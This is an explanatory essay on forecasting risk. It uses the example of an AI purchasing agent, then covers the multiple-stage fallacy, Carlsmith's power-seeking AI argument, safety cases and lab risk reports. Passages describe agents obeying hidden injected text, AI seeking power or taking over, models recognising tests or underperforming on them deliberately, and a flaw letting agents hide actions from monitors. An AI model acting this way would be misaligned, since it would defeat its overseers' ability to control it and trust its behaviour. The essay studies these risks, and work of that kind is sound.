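The lead now has a figure for every kind of failure, and a base rate to compare them with. To get through the year without a serious incident, the company has to avoid the four failures the team hasn't seen, a return of the repaired one, and any late-appearing failure. If these are independent, she can multiply the chances of avoiding each:

0.99⁴ × 0.852 × 0.90 = 0.737.

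She still has to add failures of unlisted kinds. Judging from the trial log, they make up about 5% of all failures. Because this is a share of failures and not a probability of failure, she applies it to the expected number of incidents instead of multiplying her probability by 0.95. If incidents happen independently, the chance of having none in a year is e^(−λ), where λ is the average number per year. For the listed kinds, λ is −ln 0.737 = 0.306. Those are only 95% of incidents, so the average for all kinds is 0.306/0.95 = 0.322, and the chance of having none is e^(−0.322), or 72%.

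Finally, she averages this with the 70% base rate in log-odds. The average of 0.97 and 0.85 is 0.91, which corresponds to 71%.

| Step | Input | Where the input comes from | Chance of a year without a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four listed failures | 1% each | Guess | 96% |
| Return of the repaired failure | 14.8% | Guesses, updated on one retest | 82% |
| Late-appearing failures | 10% | Guess | 74% |
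| Unlisted kinds | 5% of all failures | Count from the trial log | 72% |
| Average with the base rate | 70%, equal weight | Count of twenty companies, guessed weight | 71% |

The same shrinkage, with w at 0.5, turned her original 95% into 87%. This result is 16 points lower because she corrected the biased inputs first.

The 10% risk of late-appearing failures is the weakest input. After the trials, the lead put the chance that the agent has such a fault at 11%, so a 10% risk is right only if nearly every such fault would cause a serious incident within the year. If only half would, the risk is 5.5% and the final probability is 73%. Someone who thinks the trials were very unlike real purchasing might put the risk at 30%, which gives a final probability of 63%.

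The 5% for unlisted kinds of failure comes from a count, but using it assumes that a new kind of failure is as likely to be serious as a familiar one. At the comparable companies, two of the six serious incidents were of unlisted kinds. Using one-third instead of 5% gives a final result of 67%.

The independence assumption matters more here than in the original estimate because the probabilities are larger. The 0.737 would fall to 0.712 if no two of these failures could happen in the same year, and rise to 0.852 if they overlapped as much as possible. Some overlap is likely, since an agent that obeys hidden text may also let a friendly supplier talk it into a bad payment after six months. If the inputs are right, the true figure is therefore probably somewhat above 0.737.

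The base rate already includes all these kinds of failure, so it is a check on the other steps. Her calculation from the parts gave 72%, which is close to the base rate of 70%, unlike her original 95%. But she knew the base rate when she made her guesses, and may have leaned towards it without noticing. The agreement would be better evidence if she had written down her guesses before she knew the base rate.

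### Arguments with many steps

The lead's calculation treats success as a conjunction, meaning several things must all go right. She could also have treated a disaster as a conjunction. For a fraudster to steal a large sum, his message has to get past the filter, the agent has to obey it, the bank has to let the payment through, and the theft has to go unnoticed until it is too late to stop. Giving each step a 20% chance would make the risk look negligible, at 0.2⁴ = 0.16%, because it ignores how the steps are related. A fraudster clever enough to get past the filter is also more likely to fool the agent and the bank, so the later steps should have much higher probabilities once the first has happened.

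Splitting an outcome into a list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his account of how this happens. When people judge a later stage, they fail to assume that all the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so every extra stage lowers the answer. If an outcome has a 90% chance and someone splits it into ten stages, each stage needs an average probability of about 99%. A person who never goes above 90% will get at most 35%.

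Yudkowsky cites a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. If Trump had a 50% chance at each stage, his chance of getting through all six was 1.6%. But a candidate who wins early is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. If Trump had a 50% chance at the first stage and an 80% chance at each later stage after getting through the earlier ones, his chance of getting through all six was 16%. Trump did win the nomination, though a single surprise can't prove that a forecast was too low.

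Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future technology could revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He accepted that it is hard to imagine being in a world where several surprising things have already happened. He also admitted that his first version had so many "other" failure categories that they added up to 75%. But he said he had not been a motivated sceptic, because he had wanted cryonics to work.

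Kaufman defends the method in general by pointing to businesses, which routinely estimate the share of people who will complete each step towards a purchase and multiply those shares. He says this does much better than guessing the final share directly. This is a good defence where a company can observe thousands of customers at every step, but nobody has such data for cryonics or advanced AI. He is right, though, that two examples are too few to show that the method usually misleads.

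The chance that A and B both happen is always the chance of A times the chance of B given A, so multiplying the probabilities of the stages in this way is valid. Any error in the result comes from the numbers or from including a stage that isn't necessary.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in 2021). It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that plan with an understanding of what power would let them do. Carlsmith gives each premise in his argument a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

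| By 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
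| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. For the third premise, Carlsmith expects full control of an AI's aims to be very difficult, but he thinks developers may need much less than that if training can remove the tendencies that matter in the situations a system encounters. He also expects ordinary tests to reveal many problems. For the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and that people might still respond in time. Nuclear accidents, for example, led some countries to build far fewer reactors.

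In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note doesn't include a new figure for each premise, but small increases in two of them, from 40% to 56%, would double the total. When he tried low and high values for all six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Carlsmith discusses the same biases as Yudkowsky. He wrote shorter versions of the argument, and versions in terms of things going well, to see whether his numbers stayed consistent. He warns that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. He also treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, since a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone released a dangerous system by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

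Two of his doubts are about the argument as a whole. Specific predictions about the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed beforehand. And most of the people he talks to about AI risk already worry about it. He tried to adjust his estimates for both, but doubts he fully succeeded.

### Many routes to disaster

An argument is disjunctive if any one of several things would be enough for its conclusion. Nate Soares objects to Carlsmith's breakdown because he thinks the case for AI risk is more disjunctive. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that people will underestimate the risk if they ask whether a catastrophe will happen, and that they should ask how the world will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

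Survival then becomes the outcome with many requirements. Researchers have to find a way to make powerful AI safe, the organisation that builds it has to use their solution, and its competitors have to leave it enough time. Failure at any point could be enough for disaster. If there are ten such requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, humanity has an 11% chance of meeting them all, and the risk looks like 89%. Describing disaster as the outcome that requires ten steps, each with an 80% chance, would make the risk look like 11% instead.

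*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that slightly overestimating the chance of each route to an outcome can greatly inflate the total. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to a disaster, each with a true chance of 1%. The total risk is 18%. Someone who gives each route 5%, because 1% sounds overconfident, will get 64%.

The requirements for survival are also correlated, since a society that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people turn out to be very competent at managing AI, in which case they meet each of ten requirements 99% of the time. Otherwise they meet each one 50% of the time. Each requirement then has about a 60% chance of being met, and multiplying the ten chances as if they were independent gives 0.6%. The correct probability of meeting all ten is 18%, nearly all of it from the case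 in which people are competent. Disagreement about the final probability is then mainly disagreement about the 20%, and listing more requirements won't settle it.

A forecaster can test herself by estimating both the probability of disaster and the probability of avoiding it. Suppose she gives 60% to each of five steps towards disaster, and 60% to each of five requirements for avoiding it. Multiplying gives her 8% for disaster and 8% for avoiding it. These should add up to 100%, so at least one estimate is wrong. The lead can also check her estimate against her base rate, because the base rate doesn't depend on how she divides up the ways to fail.

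### The logistic success curve

The effect of an improvement on the probability also depends on the starting log-odds. The logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds x into a probability. It is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so adding one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.72, changes the probability a lot near 50% but hardly at all near 0% or 100%.

| Chance of success | After adding one unit of log-odds | Gain in points |
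|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

Yudkowsky uses this curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works on AI safety. In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company whose drones will fly around buying and selling goods on their own. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security after the prototype works. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, hoping to raise the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10%.

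Coral replies that the odds against Topaz are a million to one. Good advice might make success five times as likely, which would leave the odds against it at 200,000 to one, a probability that still rounds to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would take a project from 50% to 83%. Coral would therefore put her effort into projects that already have a reasonable chance, such as 15%.

She is pessimistic because she thinks Topaz lacks what Yudkowsky calls security mindset. Someone with this mindset looks for the assumptions a system's safety depends on and prefers designs that need fewer of them, whereas someone with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks them one by one. The purchasing team's filter for white text is an example of ordinary paranoia. A limit on order size in the ordering system is closer to security mindset, because it works whatever trick the fraudster uses.

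Coral concludes that a new system that has to withstand attack needs someone with security mindset in charge, or at least as a trusted co-founder. An outside adviser won't be enough, because the adviser will have to win an argument over every inconvenient measure. Investors can't easily solve the problem by hiring someone better, since people without security mindset are bad at recognising it. Coral also expects a secure project to take at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer if that is less, so a careless competitor will usually finish first.

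The mathematics of the curve is sound, but it doesn't show where a project is on it. The dialogue gives no record of similar projects to support the million-to-one odds, and no measurements for the extra development time. The main evidence is that many companies make customers choose passwords like "Password1!", when a string of ordinary words would be safer and easier to remember. Such rules suggest that nobody competent had enough influence over the login page, but they don't show how often those companies suffer serious breaches.

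One commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, questions whether lax security is a mistake, and describes banks that lose a small share of their costs to fraud and spend accordingly. Another commenter describes a medical equipment company that became fairly good at security after making one of its own developers responsible for it. The developer went to training courses and hackers' conferences, and eventually learned to judge consultants and hire specialists. This is one person's story, but it suggests that a company can acquire security skills it didn't start with.

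An estimate as extreme as Coral's should also include the chance that her reasoning is flawed. If there is a 5% chance that she has misjudged Topaz, and he would then have a 20% chance of success, his overall chance is at least 1%, which is ten thousand times her figure.

Coral worries less about a system when the company can afford its failures. She asks whether the drones carry only a little of the company's money, whether it could repay every customer after a bad day, and whether someone checks paper receipts daily. Amber answers no to all three. The purchasing company could arrange all of this, and fourteen of the twenty comparable companies had a clean year, so its project isn't at the flat end of the curve. One more unit of log-odds would raise its probability from 71% to 87%.

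### Problems of unknown difficulty

Some projects have no comparable companies, and nobody can list what has to go right. Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests a way to estimate the chance of solving a research problem when even the order of magnitude of its difficulty is unknown. As a rough test, a problem fits this description if no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30% chance of containing the true value.

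He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, and that researchers solve it once they have spent that much effort. If the difficulty lies somewhere between x and y, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it, the chance of success by the time they have spent z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 years of one researcher's work. The chance of solving it within 100 years of work is 50%, because 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. If researchers have already spent 100 years of work without success, the lower limit rises from 1 to 100. The chance that another 200 years of work will solve it is then log(300/100)/log(10,000/100), or 24%. If the upper limit were a million, the chance would be 12%.

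The formula shows why early effort is worth more. After z units of failed work, the chance that one more unit succeeds is about 1/(z × ln(y/z)), which at first falls nearly as fast as z rises. A Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, gives α/z, where α describes how quickly hard problems become rare. With α = 1, the chance of still having no solution after t more units is z/(z + t). Littlewood and Strigini used the same formula for software that has never failed.

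Cotton-Barratt treats both formulas as starting points for people who know almost nothing else about the problem. Researchers often know more. They may see that a solution is nowhere near, or have a slow method that is certain to work eventually. Both formulas also assume that the problem can be solved, though some problems turn out to be impossible. Finally, they assume that people would recognise a solution, which is doubtful for AI safety if a faulty system can pass every test.

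### The 2013 debate about MIRI's chances

In a 2013 discussion on the LessWrong forum, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, success meant building an AI that was reliably good for humanity, although Yudkowsky would also have been content if others used MIRI's work to build one. His main reason for hope was that almost nobody else was trying. He argued that adding one person makes little difference when many are already pulling a rope, but that "this is not a well-tugged rope!" He also saw no reason to expect a problem to be difficult just because it was important.

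One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had given reasons to expect progress, but that success also required MIRI to finish before anyone built a dangerous AI. Another pointed out that a lack of competitors only shows that MIRI's work won't duplicate someone else's, and isn't evidence that a small group can solve the problem.

Yudkowsky declined to give a number, writing that he had no idea how to estimate such a probability because successes tend to come by routes nobody foresaw. He thought donors could instead compare how plausibly each project might lead to a good outcome. He also distrusted the outside view here, since the same reasoning would have ruled out Google, Apple, and things he had done himself.

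Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, answered that forecasters can use evidence about individuals as well as base rates. For example, some of his fellow students had been recognizable as future billionaires from their ability, motivation and past achievements. He didn't think the evidence about MIRI was strong enough to justify a 10% chance that it would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. That outcome also depends on several things all being true. If MIRI had a 30% chance of solving the problem in time, a 50% chance that the right people would use the solution, and a 40% chance that nobody else would have found one, the chance of all three would be 6%.

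Shulman was also more optimistic about everyone else. He argued that if a few dozen people could solve the problem in 50 years, hundreds of AIs working 1,200 times as fast could do it in under a month, with people checking their work. Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that such AIs would be good at the philosophical parts of the problem, or that people could check so much work in a month. He also worried that the inside view usually makes people overconfident, and that MIRI's research might bring dangerous AI closer.

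Shulman still considered MIRI worth funding, because even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth a great deal. But donors choosing between MIRI and other projects must compare them at least roughly, which involves probabilities even if they are never written down. Shulman suggested that MIRI list what it hoped to achieve within one, three and five years, so that others could predict the results and learn from them.

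### Reporting the result

The board needs to know how far to trust the purchasing lead's estimate. To help it judge, she can recalculate the estimate, changing one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | Lower and higher alternatives | Result with each alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 70% | 46%, 88% | 60%, 81% |
| Late-appearing failures | 10% | 5.5%, 30% | 73%, 63% |
| Return of the repaired failure | 14.8% | 6.9%, 24% | 75%, 67% |
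| Share of unlisted kinds | 5% | 1%, 15% | 72%, 70% |

She should tell the board that the chance of a year without a serious incident, if the company launches, is about 71%, and plausibly anywhere from 60% to 80%. None of her inputs is precise enough to justify a single figure of 71.3%. The base rate and the risk of late-appearing failures affect the estimate most. It would be 51% if both took their worst values and 83% if both took their best.

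She can also say in advance what would change her mind.

- **More companies:** if she found another twenty with the same record, the base rate would stay at 70%, but the range it implies for the result would narrow to about 64% to 78%.
- **New tests of the repair:** if the agent passed the neighbouring cases, the result would rise to 74%. If it failed one, the result would fall to 66%.
- **A restricted start:** by her earlier guesses, three clean months with small orders and an employee approving payments would cut the risk of late-appearing failures from 10% to about 4%, and raise the result to 74%.

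None of these findings would raise the result to 90%, which would require the odds of success to be 3.6 times as high. A board that wants 90% will probably have to change the project, for example by continuing to require an employee's approval for every large payment throughout the year. The lead would then need a new reference class and base rate, because the twenty companies all let their agents pay without approval.

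## Having the estimate checked and keeping score

The lead guessed most of the inputs behind her 71%, and her team repaired the agent and wrote the trials. If they all share a mistaken belief about the agent, they could make every correction carefully and still miss the mistake. Someone outside the team should check the figure before the board relies on it. Confident insiders were wrong about the Space Shuttle and the British Nimrod aircraft, and both cases are well documented.

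### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

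NASA flew 135 missions in all and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of losing two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | About 1 in a million |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |

Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper account of a later NASA study, which put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's last. According to collectSPACE, the shuttle programme's safety office made the calculation. The office had the benefit of hindsight, since *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA's paper on the method, draws on 30 years of flights. Its figures could also be somewhat high, because the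 first 24 missions all returned safely and the figures imply only a 7% chance of that.

NASA could have found a better figure than the managers' by looking at other rockets. Feynman describes a safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected this reference class because those rockets carried no crew, and said the shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it did carry one, though nobody had shown that this difference prevented failures.

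The managers also counted near misses in their favour. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, once to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment. Officials called this a safety factor of three. But the seals weren't designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant the engineers didn't fully understand them, and one later failed on Challenger.

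IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to calculating risks contributed to the accident, and quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

People at NASA who worked on the hardware already had the better estimate. The purchasing company's board should therefore ask the employees who ran the trials to write down their own estimates before hearing the lead's.

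### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had written the safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk in time to prevent the loss.

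In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because by the rule of three, even 30 years without a fire of this kind would be compatible with one every ten years. If the people who wrote the safety case would have called the aircraft safe whatever its condition, their conclusion had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave the RAF no new information.

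An independent adviser didn't solve the problem. An adviser helps only if he reads the evidence, has time to look for what is missing and loses nothing by objecting. Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed other faults in the military's safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the equipment, and audits that checked only whether staff had followed the process. His review had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of proving safety. He told the Piper 25 oil and gas conference in 2013 that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations.

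### How to build and attack a safety case

The aviation and nuclear industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes them for the most capable AI systems, for use both by regulators and in companies' own decisions. The writer of a safety case starts with the claim to be proved, divides it into smaller claims, and gives an argument and evidence for each. The writer also records any known doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters, meaning reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

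One part of the purchasing lead's case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No fraudster will divert more than $100,000 during the year |
| Argument | The bank refuses to pay any account that an employee hasn't confirmed by telephone |
| Evidence | The bank's settings, and 50 attempts by the team to divert a payment, all of which failed |
| Recorded doubt | A fraudster could first change the supplier's telephone number in the company's records, so that the employee calls him |

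A reviewer can challenge the claim, the argument and the evidence. The claim covers fraud but not honest mistakes, so another claim has to cover mistakes such as paying $1 million for a $10,000 order. The argument fails if the doubt about telephone numbers is justified. The evidence is weak because 50 failed attempts are compatible with a 6% success rate, and the team members who made the attempts could try only the tricks they had thought of.

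The lead could answer the doubt by having employees take telephone numbers only from signed contracts. She should then add that rule to the case and let the reviewer look for a way around it. If she can't answer a doubt, she should leave it in the case, where the board can see it.

*Safety Cases (2024)* sorts arguments about AI into four categories. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even without supervision. A control argument relies on outside measures such as the bank's limits. A trustworthiness argument is that the system will behave well even though it could do harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that developers have reason to trust.

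The purchasing agent can do harm because it can spend the company's money, so the lead can't use an inability argument. A control argument suits her best, because she can check the bank's settings far more easily than the reasons for the agent's behavior.

The reviewer should also estimate the final probability without seeing the lead's estimate. Suppose he arrives at 63% and the lead arrived at 71%. When they compare their inputs, they find that the whole gap comes from the risk of late-appearing failures, which he put at 30% and she put at 10%. The board then knows which question needs more work, something it wouldn't learn by averaging the two estimates.

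### How confident to be in a safety case

A safety case usually concludes that the system is safe enough, but nobody can be certain of that. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to attach a probability to such a conclusion. They worked through an argument that an AI system couldn't give much help to cyberattackers, and estimated their confidence in each basic claim supporting it. They found the numbers hard to justify, but trying to produce them improved the argument.

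Barrett and colleagues also ran the Delphi method with language models in place of a panel of experts. In this method, experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise. Using models makes the process easy to repeat and leaves a full record of the reasons. But models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

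Confidence in a safety case is also different from the risk that the case describes. Like any argument, a safety case may be flawed, so the board also needs to know how likely a serious incident would be if the case's conclusion were wrong.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model and aimed for an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. They assumed its developers couldn't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe or deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, so low test scores wouldn't establish that it was harmless. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply methods from established safety engineering to AI safety cases and work through a case study. These methods can make an argument's weak points easier to find, though they don't replace missing measurements of failure rates.

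### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Developers can apply the same discipline before a model is finished. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and didn't claim that anyone could yet write an adequate one. It acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring unpredictable complexity.

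OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff approve and monitor training runs, and how incidents are investigated. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use inside the company or by the public. OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, and stopping training if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit.

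The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about listing the remaining risks one by one, which has the same weakness as the lead's list of five failures. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That rule would give anyone estimating risk more data, because attempts are more common than successes.

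Under the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a training run. All three work for the company that wants to train the model, so their approval does not replace an outside check. Mowshowitz would like the board and the technical staff to have a veto too.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, among other processes, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decisions. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had meanwhile found problems that OpenAI had missed, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after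 security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic publishes a document called a system card with each model, and its ratings of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing unintended aims) changed during 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment |
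|---|---|---|
| July | System card for Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August | Risk Report | Low |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The documents don't support the conclusion that Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 more dangerous than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the assessment "remains" low and refers to the August report for the reasons. The wording therefore changed before Opus 5.5 was released, and the passage doesn't explain why. The August report also focuses its main argument on other models, Mythos 5 and one called Model 2.

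*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model got the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, which covers thousands of simulated situations. Anthropic also found it much less likely than recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. But according to the system card, the model refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than any other model in the comparison when it was tested without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in practice. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz summarises the July system card and reports that Opus 5 had also improved on its predecessor. He complained that the models had become too capable for the tests of their ability to act on their own, which left Anthropic relying on impressions.

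The argument behind the "low" rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which has the structure of a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims, and among them are these:

- Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment exists, Anthropic's safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.
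- Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat.

Four smaller claims support the second of these. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment suggest that it is somewhat unlikely, as does a review of the training the models actually received.

Whether these four pieces of evidence add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts at 50% and that each piece alone would lower this to 20% ("unlikely") or 35% ("somewhat unlikely"). If the four are independent, together they lower it to 1.8%. If they all depend on one assumption, for instance that a model can't tell when Anthropic is testing it, together they may lower it little further than the 20% that the strongest piece gives alone.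 With safeguards that work 60% of the time, the risk of a catastrophe from this cause is 0.7% in the first case and about 8% in the second.

The report's limitations include the related possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also notes that abilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and that some misalignment may appear only in contexts that are harder to find than it expects. The report includes a review by Claude, but Anthropic made Claude, so this review can't replace one by an outsider.

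METR provided an outside review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions. It expects different terms for future reviews.

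A company's right to veto a review matters even if the review is published, because readers never see the reviews the company blocks. If reviewers found a serious problem in 30% of cases and companies blocked half of those reviews, only 18% of published reviews would describe one. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic blocked any reviews, and a promise to publish every review would remove the doubt.

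Readers can also assume that an outside test covered more than it did. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5 mentions that METR tested the model before release. But METR (2026) examined how much the model might speed up AI research, using five tasks over ten business days, and said it did not assess whether the model was aligned. A board that hears that an outside group tested a model should ask which claim the group tested.

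Outsiders also can't score estimates of "low" and "very low", because one reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 50. If Anthropic gave a probability range for each term, readers could tell whether the change from July to August was large.

### When the experts may be too pessimistic

Outside reviewers can be biased too. People who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe have more reason to work on preventing one, so a survey of AI safety researchers will find more pessimists than a survey of equally informed people who went into other fields.

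This can happen even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose the correct estimate from the available evidence is 10%, and people's own estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. If only people whose estimates are above 20% take up safety research, the median estimate among them will be 28%. Likewise, if only those with estimates below 5% go to work for AI companies, the median among them will be 3%.

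In February 2026, a survey of AI safety leaders found a median risk of 25% among its 59 published responses. For a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute instead chose one group of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, and another of experts on the risks in question.

| Group | Main reason for inclusion | Bad outcome | Median |
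|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Position in the field | Catastrophe from AI | 25% |
| Experts in the tournament, 2022 | Knowledge of the subject | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Record of accurate forecasts | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

Selection can't explain the whole difference between 25% and 0.38%, because extinction by 2100 is a narrower outcome than catastrophe and AI advanced a great deal between the surveys. Unpublished answers could also matter. If another twenty leaders had privately given very low figures, the median would fall to the twentieth-lowest of the 59 published answers.

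Self-selection doesn't show that the safety leaders are wrong, either. Doctors who specialise in a disease are also self-selected, and they know more about it than other doctors. Superforecasters have a bias of their own if they expect the future to resemble the past, which works well for most elections but badly for a new technology. Months of discussion during the tournament did little to reduce the disagreement between the two groups, so it probably wasn't only because one side hadn't heard the other's arguments.

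A person can also be too pessimistic about an unsolved problem because he sees the obstacles but not the methods that people will later invent to overcome them. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. NASA had a similar experience before it became so confident in the shuttle. According to IEEE Spectrum, an early calculation gave the Apollo programme less than a 5% chance of landing someone on the Moon and bringing him home, but six of the seven attempted landings succeeded. These examples are famous because the forecasts failed, though, and people rarely remember the many forecasters who correctly called a project too hard.

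### Yudkowsky's record

One way to judge a pessimist is to look at his earlier predictions. Ben Garfinkel did this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) and argued that people gave Yudkowsky's views on AI risk too much weight. Around 1999, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI more capable than people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also criticised how confident Yudkowsky was, in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, that a single project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

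Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the earliest predictions and had since publicly rejected much of his thinking from that time. They also objected that Garfinkel had picked out failures. Garfinkel had acknowledged concentrating on unfavourable cases. A fair score would also have to include Yudkowsky's successes, such as taking the risks of AI seriously long before most researchers did.

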